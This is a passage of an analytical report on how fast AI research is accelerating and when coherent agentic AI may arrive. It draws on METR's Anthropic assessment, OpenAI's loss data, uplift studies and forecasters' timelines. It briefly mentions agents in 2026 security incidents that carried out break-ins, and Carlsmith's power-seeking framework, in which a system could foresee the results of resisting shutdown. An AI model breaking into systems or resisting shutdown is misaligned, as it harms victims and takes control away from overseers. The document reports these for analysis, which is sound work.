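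METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of online notes, explains that AECI combines hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and covers about 300 models. AECI uses item-response theory to put models and benchmarks on one scale, so a model can be scored without being run on every benchmark. To detect whether progress has sped up or slowed down, analysts fit two straight lines to the scores over time and divide the later slope by the earlier one.

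In METR's main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

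Based on everything METR saw, most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the old rate.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted evidence including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could help other companies go faster. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic during talks with the company, and that criticizing redactions could affect METR's future access.

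Anthropic's view was close to METR's. In August it reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of 2. METR read the private version of that report and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The two organizations used much of the same data, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

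### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

A company can improve its models faster for reasons that have nothing to do with AI doing research. It might hire more people or discover a better training method. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. That share applies to the extra speed, not to the whole pace of progress:

extra speed = 1.9 − 1 = 0.9

part due to AI = 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72

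pace with AI's contribution alone = 1 + 0.72 ≈ 1.7

If the causes multiply instead of adding, the answer is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, which is also about 1.7. Both calculations are rough, because the 1.9 is an average over the period since October 2025, whereas the 80% describes the end of that period. METR thought that causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

The 80% share is also the least certain number in the calculation. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role and that Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. If AI's true share were 50%, its contribution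 would be a factor of 1.45.

METR confidently ruled out one alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute. But a new method can also produce a jump in pace of this size. Epoch AI found a 90% acceleration in its index in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. AI assistance probably doesn't explain that jump, because models could do far less research then than they can now.

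### Which models to include

A trend fitted to a few dozen models can change a lot when an analyst adds or removes some of them. When METR included models from every developer, the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which makes the later increase look larger.

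Including the newest unreleased models, by contrast, raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single leap, Claude Mythos Preview, with no other change in pace. The unreleased models make that explanation hard to defend.

METR's chart may show both a leap at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous commenter, redraws the chart several ways. In a version that allows for the leap, the slope after Mythos is still 1.63 times steeper. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, raises this to 1.69. The commenter suspects that the pace has only recently doubled and was closer to 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026.

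If AI accounts for 80% of the extra speed in every case, these analyses imply the following contributions from AI:

| Analysis | Acceleration | Due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Its 95% confidence interval | 1.5–2.8 | 1.4–2.4 |
| METR's other assumptions | 1.1–2.9 | 1.1–2.5 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Without the newest internal models | about 1.7 | about 1.6 |
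| dprkay, with a leap at Mythos | 1.63 | 1.5 |
| dprkay, with a leap and a ten-week delay | 1.69 | 1.6 |

Time horizons offer a partial check. As dprkay points out, steady growth in the index corresponds to exponential growth in time horizons, so a slope 1.9 times as steep should nearly halve the doubling time. METR's January data gave doubling times of 3 to 4.5 months for recent models, and the figure reported in November was 3.6 months, which shows no such change. But the November figure covers several companies' public models, and a trend fitted over a long period is slow to reflect a recent acceleration. Anthropic may still have sped up, but the figure is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has.

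### Measuring researchers instead of models

*Uplift* is how many times faster people work with AI than without it. People are poor judges of their own uplift. In informal emoji polls on Slack, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster, but METR gave the results little weight. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, its framing and its coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response in that survey as negative.

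If the figure of 12 were accurate but applied to only half of research time, the bottleneck formula would give an overall speed-up of 1.85. Staff could therefore notice an enormous difference in their work while the company's rate of progress only nearly doubled.

Controlled experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become harder to run. METR found that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% between February and June 2025. It began a second trial that August with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush et al., 2026) explains why METR no longer trusted the data from the second trial. A growing number of developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably made the measured benefit too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably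 time people who ran several agents at once.

In METR's next design, every participant had access to AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (Bravansky and Mahamud, 2026) randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives a model extra training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

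Everyone in the pilot used AI, so this figure is closer to s, the gain from one generation of models to the next, than to uplift in the usual sense. Fable 5 and Opus 4.6 may be more than one generation apart, however. The figure is probably too high an estimate of s for research as a whole, because the pilot used one well-specified task with a clear measure of success and counted human time but not time spent waiting for a computer. If work like this made up half of research time and the other half stayed the same, the overall gain would be about 1.3. The loop would then accelerate only if each advance took less than 1.3 times as much work as the last.

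Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. It based the estimate on its own models' ratings. If that 26% had taken no human time, people could have finished the whole body of work 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if much of what Claude led was work that nobody would otherwise have considered worth doing.

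OpenAI reported having an automated research intern the same month. Like an intern, OpenAI's agents still worked on problems that others had chosen. Similarly, METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though some researchers described early signs of this.

### The fall in pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that seemed to show a much larger acceleration. *Pretraining* is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict vast amounts of text. Researchers measure how well it predicts by its *loss*, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the words that come next. Loss is the logarithm of *perplexity*, the number of equally likely words the model is in effect choosing between. A model that always gives the correct next word a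 probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 models on text from its codebase that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

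*gw's Shortform* (2026) proposes a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, the model that ended this period, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Spud appeared in about March 2026, close to the bend in the chart. OpenAI could then have spent the next five or six months using the computing power it had built up on larger and larger training runs. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks any other explanation has to be more convincing.

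Delayed research could explain much of the fall in loss, but perhaps not all of it. On the steeper line, loss drops by 0.078 in six months, which would have taken three and a half years at the old rate. A two-year backlog accounts for over half of that. Larger training runs could plausibly explain the rest, and the old rate may understate the backlog, since it includes the years when OpenAI's pretraining was stalled. AI assistance may have contributed too, but its effect can't be separated from the other causes using this chart.

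If human research and a stock of unused computing power caused the drop in loss, the decline should slow in 2027 once OpenAI has used both up. If AI caused most of the drop, loss should keep falling quickly that year even without much larger training runs.

Loss also misses much of what makes a model capable, because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning at all (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. A sevenfold acceleration in loss therefore doesn't mean that models are becoming useful seven times faster.

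OpenAI published the figures even though, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote, they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands (quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic withheld data to avoid this, so outsiders can argue in some detail about the causes of OpenAI's jump but have to take METR's judgement about Anthropic largely on trust.

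### Can the loop keep going?

METR's findings show that research has sped up, but not that s exceeds d. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of the possible bottlenecks.

OpenAI's data give some reason for doubt. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, observes that the company's researchers used about ten times as many tokens in November as in July, while the number of experiments per researcher had nearly levelled off. This is consistent with a shortage of computing power, but researchers may also have been preparing each experiment better, in which case the count would understate their progress. The cost of AI assistance may also limit the speedup. According to dprkay, the heaviest-spending tenth of OpenAI's researchers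 were using at least $7,500 of tokens a day by mid-August, double the level five weeks earlier. Even if OpenAI pays only a tenth of the list price, spending can't double many more times at that rate.

The strongest argument that AI will keep speeding up its own development is that AI research suits AI unusually well. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, notes that a program can score much of the work automatically, for example by measuring a new model's loss or how fast it learns an unfamiliar video game. Patel adds that methods invented for one purpose often work for others. For example, researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, to improve machine translation. A system that was good only at AI research could therefore produce successors good at many other things.

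Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objects that most of the work is turning a vague aim into a measure that a model can't game. Patel replies that good general measures already exist and that machine learning researchers can improve training data without being experts in other fields. In a study he commissioned, better data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better model designs did, and the main data improvements were in filtering and synthetic data. His reply is convincing for pretraining but weaker for abilities that nobody yet knows how to score.

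### Faster research and coherence

Of the three tests of a coherent agentic system, coherence within a task is the one the feedback loop is most likely to help AI pass. A company that wants to automate research has a strong reason to train agents that can pursue a line of investigation for months. Such agents would then speed up the work on their successors.

Nobody yet knows how to score a model's coherence across tasks. AECI combines results from separate tasks with checkable answers, and a model can improve on every one of them without pursuing the same objectives in each. Faster research speeds up progress on what a company measures and rewards. Training and customers mostly reward finishing the assigned task, so a laboratory could double its pace of research without making its models any more coherent across tasks.

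To change this, researchers would first need a good test, perhaps one that follows many copies of a model through unrelated projects. AI could write the software and run the copies cheaply, but current models lack the judgement to design good evaluations. Some of the evidence would also have to come from real customers and colleagues, and a faster agent doesn't make them work faster.

An automated laboratory might create demand for such a test. Thousands of copies of a model working on different experiments would waste less effort if they all gave the same weight to cost, speed and reliability. The company could train these priorities into the model, but it could also write them in a shared file, as teams of agents already do, which is cheaper and makes them easier to change.

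The loop's effect on the date depends on how much of the necessary progress it speeds up. Suppose coherence across tasks is ten years away at the old pace, or at the very end of 2036. If research on it goes 1.7 times as fast throughout, coherence arrives in late 2032. If only half of the work speeds up, because the rest depends on judgement or on watching agents in ordinary use, it arrives in late 2034. If companies never make coherence a goal, faster research may not bring it any closer.

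## What dates do forecasters give, and how do they reach them?

The forecast that comes closest to describing a coherent agentic system dates from 2021, long before today's agents existed. Newer forecasts use much better data, but they predict other things, such as when AI will take over AI research.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gave a 65% chance that it would become possible and affordable before 2070 to build what he calls APS systems. The letters stand for three properties:

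- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy, and can automate them almost fully.
- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: its model of the world is good enough to predict what would follow from gaining or keeping power. For example, it could say what would happen if it resisted being turned off about as well as a person could.

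By these definitions, a thermostat neither plans nor has strategic awareness. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but it has no strategic awareness because its model covers only the board.

Carlsmith based the 65% partly on research by his employer, the funder Open Philanthropy, and also listed other forecasts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model gave a probability of more than 65% for "transformative AI" by 2070. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median forecast for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do almost everything people can) was 2038.

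The 65% is the first of six probabilities that Carlsmith multiplied to estimate the risk of a catastrophe. He gave an 80% chance that there would be strong incentives to build APS systems if they were feasible. *AI Probability Trees* lists the remaining four as 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The product of all six is about 5%. In a May 2022 note, Carlsmith raised this estimate to more than 10% but didn't change the 65%.

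A system can be feasible without being built. Carlsmith gave a 65% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and, if they were, an 80% chance that companies would have strong reasons to build them, so the chance of both was 52%. If the chance of feasibility is the same every year, 65% by 2070 corresponds to about 29% by the end of 2036.

That now looks low. The agents in the 2026 security incidents planned and carried out break-ins, and hacking is on Carlsmith's list of tasks, so on a loose reading APS systems are already close. But they could arrive without being coherent. Carlsmith says he doesn't assume that an APS system keeps the same objectives in different circumstances, that it maximizes expected utility, or that it has any objective when nobody has given it a task.

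### How the AI Futures Model works

The most detailed recent forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, the group that published the *AI 2027* scenario. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates research at a leading AI company. The model's main inputs are the company's computing power and human staff. It uses these to calculate how fast the company's methods improve, then combines methods and training compute into *effective compute*, the amount of compute that would give the same capability with a fixed set of methods. If a company trains with four times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient, its effective compute grows 12-fold.

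More effective compute means more capable AI, and the model records when AI passes certain milestones. Three of them matter most here:

- *Automated Coder (AC)*: the company would sooner lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- *Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR)*: the company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers without AI.
- *Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI)*: AI matches or beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

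Going from an Automated Coder to a SAR depends mainly on research taste, the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. The model estimates taste separately from coding because faster coding stops helping once experiments have to wait for chips, while better taste still lets a company get more out of the same chips.

The model simulates recursive self-improvement by letting better AI raise effective compute faster. With the median settings of December 2025, taste alone couldn't sustain this loop. Each doubling of AI's contribution to research would have taken 20% longer than the last, so a first doubling of six months would be followed by doublings of 7.2 and 8.6 months. But in 38% of the simulations, the doublings got shorter. If each took 30% less time than the one before, they would take 6 months, 4.2 months, 2.9 months and so on, and all of them would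 finish within 20 months of the start. The model prevents endless doubling by limiting how intelligent a system can become.

### Where to put the threshold for coding

Nobody knows exactly how capable an Automated Coder must be, so the forecasters infer it from measurable trends. They first used METR's time horizon. Each forecaster guesses how long a task an Automated Coder could complete with 80% reliability, and the model calculates when AI will reach that length. Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues explain that he cut his guess from three years to one in April 2026 because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That change alone removes 1.6 doublings, which brings his forecast forward by about six months at his estimated rate of one doubling every four months.

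The threshold is a weak basis for a forecast because forecasters can change it by a factor of three on an impression. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two alternatives. One is the revenue of the leading AI developer, which has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters extend that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just automated coding. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers.

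Their favourite is uplift in coding. An uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all, so the forecasters subtract 1 and assume that the remainder grows exponentially. If it doubles every T months, then

months until AC = T × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

In August, Kokotajlo's median estimates were that the current uplift was 2, that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20, and that the uplift minus 1 doubles every 5 months. That quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so coding would be automated in May 2028.

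The inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff surveys implied that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The remainder then grew 12-fold, from 0.25 to 3, which gives a doubling time of two months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* lengthens this to about 3.5 months, because Claude Mythos Preview had put Anthropic ahead of its long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months partly out of deference to two researchers who thought growth was slower. At the other extreme, METR's second trial with software developers suggested an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought these figures too low. Changing the inputs moves the date as follows:

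| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Doublings | Date of AC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 4.2 | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 4.2 | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 6.6 | May 2029 |
| 4 | 3.5 months | 20 | 2.7 | May 2027 |

All these dates fall within two years of each other because exponential growth quickly makes up for a worse starting point. The date depends more on the assumption that growth stays exponential. Unlike the full model, this simple version leaves out feedback from faster research, which would make the date earlier, and any slowdown in hiring or chip supply, which would delay it.

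Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date for an Automated Coder, and this made him somewhat more confident. The agreement is only a modest reason for confidence, because the methods share the same projections of compute and staff, and the forecasters chose many of the inputs by judgement. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, but admit they may have favoured values that confirmed their views.

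### How the dates moved in 2026

The December 2025 model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model, published with *AI 2027* in April 2025. Most of that delay came from better modelling, not new evidence. The earlier model did not account for research getting harder as it advances, or for the compute that experiments use. It also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help before it could automate coding.

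New evidence then moved the dates back again. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had gone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The main cause was faster growth in METR's time horizons. In August, the medians moved earlier once more, and Brendan Halstead published his own forecast for the first time:

| Forecaster | 10% chance of AC by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
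|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The three forecasts nearly agree on the earliest plausible date but differ enormously on the latest. Halstead's model gave an almost 90% chance of such a system by January 2035, which he cut to 80% because he thought the model was overconfident. He worried, among other things, that poor alignment and poor judgement might hold agents back even as their technical skill improved. He also had a reason to expect faster progress, because in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, though only on tasks with checkable answers.

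In November, the group changed its forecast again after METR's assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all gave median dates for a SAR between May and November 2027. They gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028. Three months earlier, the group's earliest forecast for a SAR had been Kokotajlo's, who gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The new forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

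### Why METR's result surprised the model

METR's figures imply that progress at Anthropic was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. In August, Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%, and the other versions had put it even lower.

The inputs are part of the reason. A coding uplift of 2 that follows Kokotajlo's trend reaches about 2.5 by November. If coding takes up half of research time and the rest goes no faster, an uplift of 2.5 speeds up research by a factor of 1.4. To reach 1.7, AI would have to make coding almost six times as fast. The model's own formulas are more complicated, but in them, too, slow experiments reduce the benefit of fast coding.

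Lifland and colleagues tried changing the model's settings and structure but didn't reach a firm explanation. Alternatively, the model may have been roughly right and the 1.7 may be too high. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall acceleration were only 1.3, which would put AI's share of it at about 1.24.

The group then used several methods to estimate when a SAR would arrive:

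| Method | Date of SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in Anthropic's automation of research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the simulations in which AI's speed-up matches 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

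The February date deserves the least weight. The existing model rarely produced a speed-up of 1.7, so the method discards almost all the simulations and relies on the few extreme ones left. If the model is wrong about why the speed-up happened, those simulations are a poor guide to what comes next. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the predicted date moved later.

The other methods don't depend on those rare simulations, but most of them use figures from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between four separate measurements would be. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks a SAR in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not. But unless there is an attempt to slow AI development, he would be surprised if nothing close to one had appeared by the end of 2028.

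### From automated research to superintelligence

In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the forecasters have misread what METR measured. METR's report covers how far AI has automated AI research, but not the next step, from a SAR to an AI that beats experts at everything else. People with later dates doubt that step because they think a system trained to do AI research might still need data from other fields that takes a long time to collect.

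Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. When researchers get more done, a sensible company gives them more chips for experiments. He calculates that if Anthropic's experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24.

Tadepalli tests claims that AI greatly speeds up research by asking what a company would give up to keep it. If AI made researchers seven times as fast, Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best models. The median OpenAI researcher would have given up only 40% of the team's headcount to use the best current models instead of the older GPT-5.2. Tadepalli converts this into a speed-up of about 1.3 times for individual researchers and 1.1 times for overall progress. He expects the true figure to be higher, since the comparison leaves out whatever GPT-5.2 already contributed.

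Forecasters have the same disagreement about superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, gives superintelligence about a one-in-three chance of arriving within a year if companies don't slow down. Mowshowitz reports that Patel now expects it by 2030.

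In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo puts the chance of superintelligence in the next few years above 50%. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks this much less likely. The summary of their debate says he gives about a 20% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029. In the conversation, he says 10–20% over three years. His median for full automation is 2040.

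They disagree mainly about a *software-only singularity*. In this scenario, AI keeps finding better ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement helps it find the next, until perhaps ten years of progress take six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to expect such a long chain of gains. Kokotajlo expects AI to automate AI research first and then quickly lose its current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than people do to learn a skill.

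The two disagree less than their median dates suggest. A forecaster who gives an event a 20% chance by 2029 and a median of 2040 is taking the early date seriously, and Patel reports that both men agreed their probabilities were not hugely different. Erdil also expects that in 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the online store Steam. This bears on coherence within a task because many games take people dozens of hours and set goals early that are reached only late. An AI that could finish any of them would have to keep pursuing an objective through long play in unfamiliar settings.

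### Companies, surveys and markets

AI companies have given dates too. In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such systems would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and could work through complex tasks for days or weeks. Redwood Research was sceptical of the date in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced goals of building an automated research intern by September 2026 and a full automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI reported that the intern was on schedule. The March 2028 date is a target rather than a median forecast, and a company may set a target it has a good chance of missing.

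Academic researchers have given much later dates. In a 2023 survey that AI Futures Project cites, AI academics gave median dates of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task without help and 2116 for the automation of every occupation. AI Impacts, which has run several such surveys, defines both milestones as machines doing the work better and more cheaply than people. Occupations consist of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, yet the two median dates are 69 years apart.

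Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Some surveys ask for the year by which a milestone has a 50% chance of happening, while others ask how likely it is by a given year. In the 2017 survey that Carlsmith cites, this difference changed the median probability of machines doing every task by 2066 from over 50% to just over 30%. Respondents apparently hadn't settled on a consistent forecast, so the exact years mean little. The direction of change between surveys is more informative. The median date for machines doing every task was 13 years earlier in the 2023 survey than in the 2022 survey.

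Dates on forecasting sites have also moved earlier. In December 2025, an aggregate of questions on Metaculus and the prediction market Manifold put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 50%. In 2021, Carlsmith found a median date of 2038 on Metaculus, though the questions differ somewhat.

The table collects these dates. Only Carlsmith's row concerns a system defined partly by its planning.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date or chance | Condition |
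|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems | Carlsmith, 2021 | 65% before 2070 | Feasible and affordable, even if nobody builds one |
| Automated Coder | Lifland and colleagues, August 2026 | Medians from November 2027 to January 2030 | Progress as fast as technically feasible |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Medians from May to November 2027 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
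| Superhuman AI Researcher | Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Under 50% in 2027 | None stated |
| Automated AI researcher | OpenAI, 2025 | March 2028 | Company target |
| "Powerful AI" | Anthropic, 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | None stated |
| TED-AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | No substantial deliberate slowdown |
| Superintelligence | Christiano, November 2026 | About 1 in 3 within a year | No slowdown |
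| Superintelligence | Patel, November 2026 | By 2030 | None stated |
| AI beyond any human expert | Erdil, November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 | Mostly through a software-only singularity |
| Full automation | Erdil, November 2026 | Median 2040 | None stated |
| AGI | Metaculus and Manifold, December 2025 | 50% by 2030 | Definitions vary |
| Machines better at every task | AI academics, 2023 | 50% by 2047 | Science continues undisrupted |
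| Every occupation automatable | AI academics, 2023 | 50% by 2116 | Science continues undisrupted |

Several of the earliest dates are conditional on nobody slowing AI down. They describe what is technically possible, so if a slowdown is at all likely, the chance of reaching a milestone by a given year must be lower than forecast. Lifland and colleagues first stated this condition explicitly in August 2026. Their earlier written explanations implied that they had allowed for slowdowns, although they had barely considered them.

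### How accurate have forecasters been?

The scenario *AI 2027* is easy to grade because its predictions were unusually specific. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace they had predicted. By July 2026, with more data, they put it at 75%. A year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second. In August, the group gave a range of 70–90%, depending on which measures it counted and how it averaged them.

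The average combines very different results. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on the programming test SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of the group's central forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace of an incorrectly drawn curve that the group had published. Naam found that the scenario's horizons were over 100 times as long as those on real work inside OpenAI, so the scenario's accuracy depends on whether we compare it with benchmarks or ordinary work.

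Uplift, AI's contribution to progress, is the measure that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and it has been the hardest to grade. In February and August 2026, the forecasters judged it well behind the scenario, mainly because they had lowered their estimate of its starting level. In November, they concluded from METR's report that it was five months ahead. Uplift can't have jumped that far in three months, so at least some of those estimates must have been badly wrong.

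*AI 2027* was also faster than the group's average expectation. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* describes it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, and Kokotajlo's median for an explosion of AI progress had already moved from 2027 to 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared. Progress at three-quarters of the scenario's pace therefore doesn't mean the forecast failed, and it is faster than most people expected.

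Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. The public and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Some of these forecasts come from LEAP, a three-year survey of experts, superforecasters and the public (Forecasting Research Institute, *Introducing LEAP*). Most LEAP panelists expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, and the companies reached $100 billion by July.

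The forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance of such a solution by the end of 2027.

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, it was reasonable to expect it in six to 18 months. If longer forecasts also take up to three times as long to come true, Anthropic's powerful AI would arrive before the end of 2030, and OpenAI's automated researcher between March 2028 and early 2033. This adjustment is crude because Todd had short predictions in mind, but both milestones would still fall within the window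 that ends in 2036.

Forecasters' track record has two limits. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the people who foresaw AI's technical progress did so largely by extending straight lines on charts, and did much worse on politics, economics and culture. Those areas will increasingly affect how fast AI develops. The record also consists almost entirely of predictions about tests, revenue and particular achievements. Nobody has forecast a measure of coherence across tasks and then checked the result, so good past forecasts of capability are little reason to trust anyone's date for a coherent agentic system.

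### What each milestone would imply about coherence

A forecast of an Automated Coder is partly a forecast of coherence within a task, to a degree that depends on the threshold. Under Kokotajlo's time-horizon threshold, an Automated Coder would finish year-long software projects 80% of the time, which is as much persistence as the professional standard requires. The uplift threshold could be met by thousands of agents that each do jobs of a few days while people decide what to build, because the company might still prefer those agents to its engineers.

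A SAR requires more, because the company no longer needs human researchers. The AI has to choose its own directions, run investigations for months and notice when one is going nowhere. This takes coherence within an open-ended task, where current agents are weakest. The AI would also need to make reasonably consistent trade-offs between time, compute and the value of a result, or it would waste too many chips to beat the best human team. But since every copy would work for the same company on the same problem, a SAR could follow priorities from a shared file and have no steady objectives outside AI research. OpenAI's automated researcher would need about as much coherence, or less if people kept choosing its projects.

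TED-AI comes closest to satisfying all three tests. Expert work includes running long projects and making decisions under competing demands. An AI that matched top experts at virtually everything would therefore very probably be coherent within tasks, and its preferences would be about as consistent as theirs.

It would also leave less room for copies of a model to act for different objectives. In the earlier example, one copy protected patients' data and another put similar records on a public server. No good engineer at a hospital or a clinic would put them there, so two copies working at expert level would agree. They could still differ where professional standards leave a choice open, such as how much to spend on speed when the client hasn't said. An AI that can carry its priorities from job to job also may not do so if its developer has trained it to adopt each customer's. The same applies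 to superintelligence and to Anthropic's powerful AI, although powerful AI need only match experts in most disciplines.

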